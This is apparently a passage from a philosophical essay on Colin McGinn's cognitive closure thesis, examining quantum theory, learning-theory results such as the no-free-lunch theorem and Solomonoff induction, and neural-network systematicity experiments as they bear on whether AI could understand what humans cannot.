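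The most familiar candidate for an intelligible non-CALM explanation is explaining what people do by their reasons. Maria took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. A child can understand this, and it doesn't involve building the action out of smaller pieces. McGinn himself denies that a decision is a compound of the desires behind it, and he says that people acquire this kind of psychology easily and are baffled only when they try to explain its basic concepts. So he could reply that CALM governs theories, and that everyday talk about reasons comes from a different part of the mind. That reply is consistent, but he would be conceding that people find some non-CALM explanations perfectly intelligible and that the hypothesis holds only for reflective theorizing.

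Identity is another candidate. Pavlov (2024), in *Мистерианство на границе философии сознания и когнитивных наук*, a Russian review of recent arguments about McGinn, recalls an example from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. We can know that Charles Dodgson was Lewis Carroll without any intuitive insight into how he could have been. We only need good grounds for thinking that Dodgson wrote *Alice in Wonderland*. The identity also explains things, such as why nobody ever saw the two men shaking hands, without any parts or laws. Some philosophers would like to say the same of pain and a certain brain state. McGinn's complaint is that this leaves out what pain is like, not that identities are unintelligible in general.

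Pavlov himself suggests that computer programs may threaten the hypothesis, because people understand and write them even though a program is not literally the sum of the electrical events in the machine that runs it. But an engineer can trace, step by step, how each instruction corresponds to changes in the circuits, which is the kind of transparent mapping McGinn has in mind. Programs therefore show that a CALM explanation does not require a thing to be the literal sum of its parts, but they do not show that people can understand something without a CALM explanation.

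Quantum physics is the best example of a successful theory that is not compositional. A polarizing filter either lets a photon, a particle of light, pass or blocks it. Physicists can prepare pairs of photons in two ways, A and B. In both kinds of pair, each photon taken alone passes a filter half the time, whatever the filter's angle. If both filters are upright, the two photons in either kind of pair always do the same thing. But if both filters are tilted 45 degrees to the same side, the photons in an A pair always do the same thing, while those in a B pair always do opposite things.

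A complete description of each photon on its own is therefore the same for A and B, but the pairs behave differently. The behavior of a pair does not follow from the properties of its members, unlike the weight of a block of ice, which follows from the properties of its molecules. McGinn does not specify the "certain respects" in which he says quantum physics lacks a CALM interpretation, but this is clearly one of them.

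Nevertheless, people discovered this theory, and they use it to make extremely precise predictions. The theory assigns each way an event can happen a number called an amplitude, which can be negative (or, more generally, complex). To find the chance of the event, a physicist adds the amplitudes and squares the size of the result. If a photon can reach a spot by two routes, each with an amplitude of 0.1, then each route alone gives a chance of 0.1² = 0.01, but together they give 0.2² = 0.04. If one amplitude is 0.1 and the other is −0.1, the chance is zero, so opening a second route can stop photons from arriving. Students can do this calculation even though everyday life doesn't prepare them for the result.

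So failing to fit the CALM format, in the compositional sense, is not enough for closure, and whatever keeps people from a theory of consciousness must involve something more.

### Having a theory and grasping it

Quantum physics also raises doubts about whether a mind has to find an explanation intelligible in order to reach it. Vlerick and Boudry's main objection is to this requirement. They distinguish two things "understanding" can mean. Representational access is a relation between a theory and the world, and people have it when they can state and use a correct theory of something. Intuitive understanding is a relation between a theory and a mind, and people have it when the theory they hold makes sense to them. (Vlerick and Boudry call this psychological understanding, and the 2020 paper calls it imaginative understanding.) Either can exist without the other, which gives four possibilities.

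| | The theory makes intuitive sense | The theory does not make intuitive sense |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach the true theory | Why ice floats | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| People cannot reach the true theory | A satisfying but false theory of consciousness | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of overlooking the top right cell. He concludes that people cannot reach the true theory of consciousness. They say his evidence is that people find the subject bewildering, as when he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Bewilderment shows at most that the true theory falls in the right-hand column. It might still be in the top row, with quantum mechanics.

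They add that intuition has misled people in both directions. Aristotle's physics and the theory that the sun goes around the earth made good sense to people for centuries, and both were false. Conversely, the claim that solid objects are mostly empty space once seemed absurd.

The accusation is partly unfair, because McGinn's evidence includes the CALM hypothesis, which is an attempt to explain people's bewilderment and not just a report of it. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge it in a footnote as a more targeted argument but don't answer it there. Boudry and colleagues later call it speculative and complain that it bears little relation to current cognitive science, which is a fair criticism but doesn't show that it is false. The distinction does weaken CALM as an argument for closure, though, because CALM is a theory about what people can make intelligible. To draw a conclusion about what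 they can discover, McGinn needs the further claim that people cannot come up with theories in any other format. He does say that the correct theory is not among those people can generate. But quantum mechanics is evidence that people can sometimes generate theories in another format, given enough experiments and mathematics.

Boudry and colleagues turn this into a dilemma about whether people are closed to the quantum world. If they are, closure is compatible with having an extremely accurate theory, and McGinn's claim about consciousness is much less alarming than it sounds. If they are not, feeling baffled is very weak evidence of closure. Boudry and colleagues find it curious that philosophers who share McGinn's outlook have not explored the case. McGinn did touch on it in a 1993 note, where he said that foundational questions in science might involve the same biases that make philosophy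 hard, but he did not say there whether people are closed to the quantum world.

McGinn's best answer is probably that quantum physics, like gravity, is a puzzle and not a mystery, because physicists have a theory of it that works. Consciousness does differ in having no such theory today, but the CALM hypothesis was supposed to explain why it has none. Since quantum physics and consciousness both fail to fit the CALM format, the format can't explain why we have a theory of one and not the other.

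### Whether access without understanding is worth anything

Others have defended McGinn by questioning whether representational access matters much. In the Turkish article *McGinn'in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020) asks whether a family that owns an encyclopedia full of correct scientific theories thereby has access to those theories. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read could read out an account of Newton's physics. If that counts as access, it is not what McGinn meant by the word, and if it doesn't, Vlerick and Boudry need to add a further condition.

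Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu adopts the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig's condition that a person who understands a theory has to grasp how its claims support and explain one another. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu concludes that this grasp is necessary for cognitive access, so that an argument showing that people cannot grasp a theory in this way also shows that they are closed to it.

The examples show that reciting a theory isn't enough, but the conclusion goes too far. The seven-year-old can't work out where a thrown ball will land. A physicist can predict what photons will do in an experiment that nobody has tried, find the mistake in a student's derivation, and say which assumptions a result depends on. Physicists therefore grasp how the claims of quantum mechanics support one another, though they may lack a further sense of how the world could be like that. The physicist meets Kvanvig's condition and the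 child doesn't, so the condition can't show that access requires this further sense.

Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu has a better objection to another part of the argument. Vlerick and Boudry assume that people can intuitively grasp the existing theories of consciousness even if all of them are false. But many people who know these theories well don't feel that any of them makes sense of consciousness. Materialism, for example, leaves them wondering why a particular brain state should hurt. The old astronomy is not a good parallel either, because people were never closed to the motions of the planets and eventually got them right. The bottom left cell of the table may therefore have no clear examples. This does not save McGinn's position, though, because the dispute with him is about the top right cell.

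Pavlov's defense is more promising because it is about evidence. A tesseract, he says, is a model that becomes available as soon as mathematicians add a fourth dimension, and experiments confirm that space-time is curved. The philosophy of consciousness has many theories that contradict one another. People have representational access to all of them, meaning they can state and discuss each one, but it is unclear how they would tell which is true. On Pavlov's reading of McGinn, intuitive understanding would distinguish the real explanation from the others.

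The contrast between access and understanding leaves out the problem of recognizing the right theory. A computer could print every text up to a certain length. If the true theory of consciousness can be stated within that length in existing words, the output would contain it, but nobody would understand consciousness any better. Having the theory in a useful sense means knowing which text states it. Experiments can identify the right theory in physics, but it is often unclear what could do so in philosophy. Intuition may not be able to, since people have often found false theories satisfying. Their intuitions about consciousness also disagree, which is partly why there are so many theories of it. If there is no other test, people lack a way to check answers, which is a different problem from being unable to think of them. An AI system with a new theory of consciousness would have the same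 difficulty showing that its theory was right.

Pavlov also objects to the idea that a scientific community could know what no individual can. Boudry and colleagues point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle detected in 2012, although the community as a whole does. Pavlov asks who would possess such knowledge in the case of consciousness if each member of the team remained closed to it. People cannot merge into a single larger thinker. His objection works if every member lacks the same kind of concept, because adding more people who lack it won't help, but it fails if the problem is only too large for one person, because members can then each understand a part, as they did with the Higgs discovery. McGinn thinks the difficulty with consciousness is one of kind, so he can accept everything Boudry and colleagues say about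 large collaborations without changing his view.

Their observations about how physicists learn are harder for him to accept. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results. After years of practice, an expert can make rough estimates and often senses that an answer is wrong before finding the error. The expert still needs the mathematics and may never have a complete picture, but intuitive understanding seems to come in degrees and grow with use. Boudry and colleagues compare its limits to a swamp in which progress gets slower and slower, whereas McGinn's account suggests a wall. If understanding can grow out of using a theory, people don't need that understanding before they have the theory, but they still need some way to arrive at the theory.

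A theory might also come from minds that think very differently. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, considers alien scientists whose representations would be unintelligible to people. He argues that this would put only some ways of representing the world out of human reach, and would not close people to the things represented. Physics has a mild version of this. Physicists usually describe a quantum system with a wave function, which assigns it amplitudes, but they can also use a Wigner function, which looks like an ordinary probability distribution except that some of its values can be negative. Both give the same predictions. Few physicists learn to use Wigner functions, and those who don't are not closed to any part of the quantum world.

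## Whether any learning system could be free of closed questions

McGinn's talented Martians have solved the mind-body problem, but he never says that they could solve every problem. A mind that escaped human limits might have others. Some philosophers think every mind must have limits, because its definite structure always prevents it from understanding some things. Others think that people can already understand anything that has an explanation, in which case AI has no human limit to escape.

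### Why structure might always leave something out

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the general claim that people's own make-up restricts the kinds of problems they can solve, and hence the kinds of things they can know. As Boudry and colleagues explain, Fodor thought that every finite cognitive system, human or not, has a built-in structure that restricts which representations it can process, so there are bound to be thoughts it cannot think. He dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent.

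But a structure doesn't have to leave out anything in the subject at hand. Decimal notation has ten digits and strict rules about their position, yet it can represent every whole number. It can represent one third only as an endless string of 3s, while base three, which uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2, represents it as 0.1. So decimal notation does leave something out, but we can only find out what by comparing the notation with the numbers, and a notation with a different structure can represent it.

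Chomsky argues, in a passage McGinn quotes in a note, that people can solve some problems because their minds have a particular structure, and that the same structure must make them unable to solve others. His model is the language faculty, whose limits also let a child pick up English in a few years. He denies that the mind could be a "universal instrument", a phrase Descartes used to set human reason apart from any machine. Chomsky adds that people are lucky not to have such an instrument, because it would serve "equally badly for all contingencies".

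He says that the problems people can't solve will either need more time and memory than they have or lie beyond their intelligence in principle, and only the second kind would be closed to them. So his argument, as stated, doesn't show that any question is closed to people.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Chomsky's remark about an instrument that serves everything equally badly has a mathematical counterpart. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, the computer scientist David Wolpert (1996) proved that if every possible rule counts equally, no method of learning from examples does better than any other on cases it has not seen. An example with three inputs is enough to show why this "no-free-lunch" theorem is true.

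Suppose three switches, each set to 0 or 1, control a lamp. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to set the switches. A rule for the lamp says "on" or "off" for each of the eight settings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Three people see what the lamp does in five settings:

- 000: off
- 001: on
- 010: on
- 011: off
- 100: on

Each observation halves the number of remaining rules, so five observations leave 256 ÷ 2⁵ = 8. These eight rules differ only in their outputs for the three unseen settings, 101, 110 and 111.

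Ana thinks the lamp is on when exactly one switch is at 1. Ben thinks it is on when the number of 1s is odd. Carla thinks it is on when the first switch is at 1 or the other two differ. All three rules fit the five observations. For the unseen settings, Ana predicts off, off, off; Ben predicts off, off, on; and Carla predicts on, on, on. The table shows how many of these predictions would be right under each of the eight remaining rules.

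| Lamp at 101 | Lamp at 110 | Lamp at 111 | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| off | off | on | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| off | on | off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| on | off | off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| on | on | off | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| on | on | on | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Everyone's total is 12 out of a possible 24, the score they would expect from flipping a coin. At each unseen setting, four of the eight rules give "on" and four give "off", so any prediction is right under exactly half of them. The same is true whatever results they saw in the first five settings, and therefore across all 256 rules.

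Wolpert's theorem also covers methods for choosing between methods. Researchers often use cross-validation, which tests each method on data held back from it and picks the one that does best. If every rule counts equally, "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst, succeeds just as often.

The theorem applies when each answer is either right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) had noted in a working paper that some methods have an advantage under other kinds of scoring. Suppose Ana could answer with any number from 0 for "off" to 1 for "on", and her penalty were the square of her error. Answering 0 or 1 would give her an average penalty of 0.5 per setting, while answering 0.5 would always give her a penalty of 0.25. Hedging would improve her score, though she would know no more about the lamp.

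A learner that reliably beats chance on new cases must therefore favor some rules over others, and the rules it favors must be common in the world where it operates. Wolpert draws this conclusion in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), arguing that even scientists' trust in cross-validation amounts to a bias toward one kind of world.

The theorem doesn't show that any rule is closed to any learner. If Ben's rule is the true one, Ana will find out as soon as she sees 111. She can think of all 256 rules and only tries some before others. Vlerick compares such biases to the habits of chess players, who protect their queen and so overlook many legal moves. Computer scientists call Ana's slant a preference bias, as opposed to a restriction bias, which prevents a learner from ever arriving at certain rules. The single unit has a restriction bias, which is why it could not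 compute exclusive or. It can compute 104 of the 256 rules for three switches. The other 152 are closed to it however much data it gets, but a network with one hidden layer can compute them all.

Chomsky's remark equates universal scope with lack of bias. A learner with no preferences would indeed do equally badly on every problem, since someone who gave the eight remaining rules equal weight could only guess. But a learner can prefer some rules without excluding any, so it could be good at some problems and not closed to any.

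The classical theory of machine learning offers a better case for his trade-off. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that this theory can guarantee in advance that success on the training data will carry over to new data, but only for a learner with a limited range of rules, so the guarantee requires leaving some rules out. If a learner can only draw straight lines and one of its lines separates a thousand good mangoes from the bad ones, that is evidence that the line will work on the next mango. A learner that could draw any shape would have found one that fits whatever the data were, so its fit would not be evidence about the next mango.

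The classical theory also has a way around this. A designer can sort the rules into classes, from simple to complex, and have the learner accept a more complex class only when the improvement in fit justifies it. Together, the classes can then cover an unlimited range of rules. The guarantee is weaker for rules in the more complex classes, so the learner needs more evidence to learn them, but it is not closed to them.

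### A learner that considers every computable hypothesis

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff took this idea as far as it can go. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) analyzes his method, which predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. The method starts with every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives each some weight. Its prediction is the weighted average of their predictions, and hypotheses gain weight when they predict well.

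This method has a strong guarantee on its total prediction error. Suppose a predictor receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits at each step, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came up. The penalty is one bit for a 50–50 guess and almost zero for a confident correct prediction. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 1/1024, the weighted average gives any string at least 1/1024 of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The method's total penalty is therefore at most log₂ 1024 = 10 bits higher than if it had used the true hypothesis from the start, however long the string gets.

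Even a learner that could learn every computable pattern might have closed questions about patterns, because some strings follow no computable rule. Nobody knows whether nature contains any such strings. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

A worse problem is that no computer can run the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963. Given any program that predicts the next symbol, we can build a string by running the program at each step and adding whichever symbol it rates less likely, or either one if they are tied. This recipe is itself a program, so the string has a computable rule. But the predicting program never gives more than a 50% chance to the symbol that comes next, so it never learns the rule. Every such program therefore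 fails to learn some computable pattern. Solomonoff's successors settled for a version that a computer can approximate but never finish calculating, and Sterkenburg shows that a generalized form of Putnam's argument defeats it too.

Even Solomonoff's ideal method has a bias. It gives more weight to hypotheses with short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), this is the theory's main limitation, because for a finite amount of data someone could choose a language that makes any hypothesis they like count as simple.

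### Different learners, different biases

Real neural networks fall far short of Solomonoff's ideal, but they are also biased towards simple rules. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) surveys the evidence. Researchers have found that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. Training also tends to find a simple function before a more complicated one. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* explains part of the effect. Developers commonly train networks in a way that keeps the weights small, which pushes the networks strongly towards functions that a short program can compute.

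Neural networks' preference for simplicity can be a handicap. Imagine a panel with a hundred switches and a lamp that is on when an odd number of ten particular switches are at 1. Knowing the positions of nine of those ten doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, because the tenth can always reverse the result. Training works by small improvements, so a network has almost nothing to improve on until it has found all ten. Networks can learn rules like this from enough examples, so for them the difficulty is a bias and not closure.

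*Sometimes less is more*, a 2026 study, reports that transformers are so strongly biased toward simplicity that they fail to learn from certain data sets constructed with some wrong labels. Other researchers have used unusual units to build networks that are biased toward complicated functions. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the design, and two neural networks can differ in this respect as much as a network differs from a person.

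A preference for simplicity may not be just good reasoning that any sensible mind would share. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word "simplicity" makes that idea look more secure than it is. The classical theorems are about the whole range of rules open to a learner. The newer explanations of why large networks work are about the simplicity of the one function a network ends up with, and no theorem connects that to success on new cases. So the claim that simple functions are more often right is an assumption about the world. It seems to work well for networks on many tasks, but nobody knows whether the true theory of consciousness is simple in the sense that networks prefer.

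Human biases may have causes that don't apply to machines. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many of them to three limits: people have one lifetime to learn in, one brain to compute with, and no way to copy what one brain has learned into another. AI systems can have far more data and computing power, and their developers can copy what one system has learned directly into the next.

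Griffiths argues that people break problems into parts because their computing power is limited. His example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers with enough computing power have shown that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, and the computer stores them in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves because they work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, but their method fits in a short booklet. He also mentions a proposal that human languages are compositional because people have so little time to pass on what they know.

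If people think in terms of parts only to save effort, a machine with more computing power might not need to, and the CALM format would be peculiar to humans. But Griffiths discusses only splitting a task into steps, which is different from explaining a thing by its components. His example also suggests that a machine that didn't think in terms of parts might be unable to explain its answers. The table gives the shortest solution to every cube but doesn't explain any of them. McGinn's Martians are supposed to understand the relation between mind and brain, not just have a list of correct answers about it.

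### The case that nothing is closed to people

The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and people can use computers to make up for their own lack of both. So in his view, an alien or an AI system might think much faster than people and remember much more, but it could not understand anything that people in principle cannot. He compares the claim that some natural facts are beyond human explanation to an appeal to the supernatural.

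Boudry and colleagues similarly suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which have a fixed set of abilities, while humans, with their tools and culture, may be like universal computers. Digital computers descend from adding machines and mechanical looms, but in principle only tasks that need infinite resources are beyond them.

They also describe how understanding could keep growing. People make sense of unfamiliar things by comparing them with familiar ones, and whatever they come to understand this way can become the basis for the next comparison. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. Much later, Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system, with electrons as planets. Physicists have since replaced his model, but students still start with it. There is no obvious limit to how long such a chain of comparisons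 can get.

If this view is right, the search for an AI that understands what humans cannot is a mistake, and AI can help only by working faster and remembering more. That might still matter a great deal in practice, because people alive today cannot use a theory that would take a million years to find.

### From computing anything to understanding anything

Deutsch's argument depends on a step from computing to understanding. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out any program by hand. They could play chess as well as a chess program does without knowing that the numbers described a chess game. The universality of computers therefore shows that people can reproduce the output of any other computer, but not that they would understand it.

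Someone who agrees with Deutsch could reply that understanding is a computation, and that a brain, as a universal computer, could run it directly instead of following it on paper. But a computer is universal because its user can load any program into it, and nobody can load a program into a brain. Experience and teaching change a brain only in the ways its learning mechanisms allow, so a person who can follow any set of rules may still not be a universal explainer. McGinn and his critics disagree about whether the changes that learning allows could ever add up to an understanding of consciousness.

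The comparison with the supernatural also doesn't apply to McGinn's view, because he thinks the closed facts are natural. Universality does support the weaker conclusion that if an AI system found a theory of consciousness that made correct predictions, people could run the same program and check the predictions themselves. They would have representational access to the theory even if only the AI understood it.

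Dennett reaches a similar conclusion to Deutsch through an argument about language. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioğlu, 2016) quotes the argument, which uses Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every possible book. One of the books must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will in under 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences, and another must be the best one on consciousness. If people can in principle understand every sentence, Dennett asks, couldn't they understand these books?

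The best book on consciousness may still be wrong, because all the books on it may be wrong. If the books may use only words that people already understand, the solution might not be in any of them, just as the language of "step", "left" and "right" has no sentence about colors. If they may introduce new words, as physics textbooks do, it is not obvious that people could understand every sentence. For example, a reader can parse "the wave function is complex-valued" without knowing what it means. Good textbooks do teach new concepts, which gives Dennett's argument some support, but he still needs to show that a book could teach the concepts needed to explain consciousness.

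The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further and calls it a conceptual truth that anyone who can formulate a problem can formulate its solution. He says understanding a question is "necessarily coupled with understanding its possible answers". This is plausible for a question like "Is it raining?", which contains its possible answers, but much less plausible for "why" questions. For example, people could ask why iron rusts long before anyone had the concept of oxygen.

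### The analogy with animals

McGinn also argues by analogy with monkeys. They are closed to the nature of electrons, and human minds evolved too, so people are probably closed to some things as well. Dennett and Kriegel object that monkeys don't understand questions about electrons, while people do understand the question of how brains produce experience. Monkeys are therefore not an example of a mind that can ask a question but never answer it.

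Demircioğlu defends McGinn by dividing closure into linguistic and non-linguistic kinds. Closure is linguistic if the animal would have to understand questions about a property to grasp it, and non-linguistic if that ability is irrelevant. Dogs, for example, can't tell red from green very well, and a dog that learned to ask about red would still not see it. Demircioğlu concludes that Dennett and Kriegel's objection does not affect the analogy with non-linguistic closure. If language would not remove an animal's limit, then having language is no reason to think people are free of such limits.

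His defense establishes fairly little, as he acknowledges. He compares McGinn's argument to one by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they receive sunlight and have moons. An argument like that can only make an idea worth taking seriously. The dog is also an imperfect model for people, who understand ultraviolet light well and have built instruments to detect it, even though they can't see it.

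The analogy gives some reason to expect gaps in what an AI could understand, because a machine is also a particular product with particular strengths. But it gives no reason to expect the same gaps that humans have. The argument itself relies on different minds having different gaps, since monkeys cannot understand electrons and people can.

Demircioğlu notes that even if people could answer every question they can formulate, they might still be closed to something, since there could be questions they can't formulate. This possibility is no help to McGinn in the case of consciousness, which people ask about all the time, but it is the subject of Wolpert's essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*

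### Whether finite strings of symbols are a limit

Wolpert (2022) starts from the paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't conceive of a question. He asks whether there are things as basic as questions and answers that humans can't conceive of. He suspects that human language, which he calls "horribly limited", restricts human thought in this way. Everything people say or write is a finite string of symbols from a finite set. Mathematics is ultimately a language of this kind too, so it may have the same limitation.

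The finite strings of any one language cannot describe every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. If we list all the sequences the language can describe, we can construct another whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. This sequence differs from every one on the list, so the language cannot describe it. Adding a description of it to the language produces a new list, which leaves out another sequence. But a finite text can still state truths about all endless sequences at once, as this paragraph does. It is unclear whether explaining anything in nature would require describing one of the missing sequences.

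Wolpert also considers hypothetical machines that are more powerful than any computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Theorists can define a machine with an "oracle" that always answers this question correctly. But that machine can't tell in general whether machines with the same oracle will stop. A stronger oracle can answer that question, but machines with the stronger oracle have the same limit, so the hierarchy of oracles never ends.

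His own essay is a finite string of symbols, as he recognizes, so it can't describe whatever such strings leave out. He suggests that people might put the question to possible successors of humans, including future AI. Current AI systems would be no better placed to answer it, because a language model reads and writes finite strings of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and the computer stores the model itself as a finite string of 0s and 1s. If finite strings limit what a mind can understand, every digital computer shares that limit with human language.

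### Some limit or this limit

Every mind could be closed to some question even if no single question is closed to every mind, just as everyone has a birthday but no day is everyone's birthday. Fodor's and Chomsky's arguments, like the theorems, support at most the claim that every mind has some limit.

Wolpert has also proved that no intellect inside a universe can know everything about it, as Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* describes. A puzzle shows how a limit can apply to every mind but differ for each. If a machine that can only say "yes" or "no" is asked whether its answer to this very question will be "no", either answer will be wrong. A bystander who knows how the machine works can answer correctly. But if the bystander were also restricted to "yes" and "no", they would fail the same question about their own answer.

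Putnam's argument has the same form. The string that one prediction program fails to predict is easy for another program that contains the recipe for making it, but that second program fails on a different string.

Combining different minds helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a team of a thousand prediction programs pools its forecasts in a weighted average, as Solomonoff's method does. The average is also a program, so Putnam's recipe produces a string that it fails to predict. The average loses at least one bit at every step, and its total loss can exceed any member's by only a fixed amount, so every member must fail on that string as well. Any finite team of programs therefore has a string that none of its members can predict, although a program outside the team could still predict it.

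The questions in these proofs are hard for a mind because they are built from that mind's own workings. McGinn's questions don't seem to come from a mind trying to predict itself, since people are as puzzled by how a bat's brain produces experience as by how their own does. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that an AI system must share the human difficulty with consciousness. But having different limits from humans would not guarantee that it escaped this one. Chimpanzees and people, for example, differ enormously in what they can understand, and neither species has explained consciousness.

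## Whether neural networks think in combinations

McGinn's reason for the human limit would apply to an AI system only if it also approached everything as a combination of simple elements under rules. In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that being a neural network doesn't by itself make a system think this way. They meant this as a criticism, because they took human thought to be combinatorial and wanted a theory of the mind to explain why. But if McGinn is right, a mind that didn't rely on combination might understand things that people can't.

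### The systematicity challenge

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, meaning that the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have others made of the same parts. In their example, a tourist with a phrase book could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind with such gaps "punctate", and they were prepared to bet that even animals generally don't have one.

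Their explanation is that thoughts have parts. If the thought that John loves Mary contains a symbol for John, a symbol for Mary and a symbol for loving, then a mind that can form it has everything it needs to think that Mary loves John. A network could instead have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". These units would be no more closely related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle", so the network could learn one without ever learning the other.

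Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. Engineers can build a symbol-processing computer out of network units, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the brain might be such a machine. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain the remaining objection by imagining a language with only four sentences, such as "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob". A simple list can store this language, but if every speaker knows all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why nobody knows only three.

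Combinatorial symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recalls the philosopher Ken Aizawa's argument for this and extends it to transformers, which combine representations of words with no guarantee that they can recombine them in every way. A grammar could, for instance, allow "Mary" only after the verb, so that "John loves Mary" would be a sentence but "Mary loves John" would not. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that someone has to add this restriction on purpose, whereas an ordinary grammar is systematic by default. That is a fair point about which theory explains more, but it doesn't predict what a particular network will learn, which researchers have had to find out by experiment.

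### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small language called SCAN to test neural networks. It has 13 words and 20,910 commands, and each command translates into a sequence drawn from six basic actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The results depended heavily on which commands they held back.

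| Commands held back for the test | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every combination that uses "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination that uses "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, a network practiced the single command "jump" thousands of times and saw "walk twice", "run left" and so on, but never "jump twice", which a person would find trivial. "Turn left" was easier because the network had seen the same action as part of other commands, such as "walk left". When some combinations that included "jump" were added to the training, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3% after 8 examples, 77.8% after 16 and 88.4% after 32. Even a network that did well could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

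*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the SCAN test does not necessarily measure strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better on SCAN, but their errors still followed no systematic pattern.

Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might learn rules if it was trained on many related languages instead of one. Six years later, they tested this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers, on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own made-up language. Some words stood for colored circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one and "dax fep" means three red ones, the network should work out that "wif fep" means three green ones. After training, the researchers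 froze the network's numbers, so it had to learn each new language only from the examples in front of it.

Twenty-five people given the same kind of task answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, against 82.4% for the network. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%. On the "jump" test in SCAN, the method cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22% with the same type of network. So the earlier failure came from the training, not from any inability of networks to represent the rule. But the method had a 100% error rate on the SCAN test that requires longer sequences of actions.

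Goodale and Mascarenhas retested a version of this network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on strictly rule-following answers. They generated 100 new questions in the language that the human participants had learned, and tried each with every assignment of words to colors. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. For one type of question, accuracy was 62% when the new color was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the color should make no difference. The network had practiced rules whose outputs were between two and eight circles long. It could learn a new word meaning "repeat this" a given number of times if the number was in that range, though it did worse on higher numbers, and it could not learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When they retrained the network without rules that had four-circle outputs, it could not reliably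 learn "repeat four times" from examples.

They expect people would have no trouble with these questions, but did not test any people. Their results are consistent with a learner that acquires a combinatorial skill in the cases its training covers and loses it where that coverage ends. Lake and Baroni had already conceded that the network does not automatically handle kinds of generalization it hasn't practiced.

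Large language models have a gap that looks even more like the one in the original challenge. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) notes that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Such a model can still process both sentences and reason about either one if it appears in the text, but it fails to retrieve a fact it learned in the opposite order. Many people who can name the capital of Burkina Faso would hesitate if asked which country has Ouagadougou as its capital. This gap in recall is compatible with being able to think both thoughts.

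### Where the tests stand in 2026

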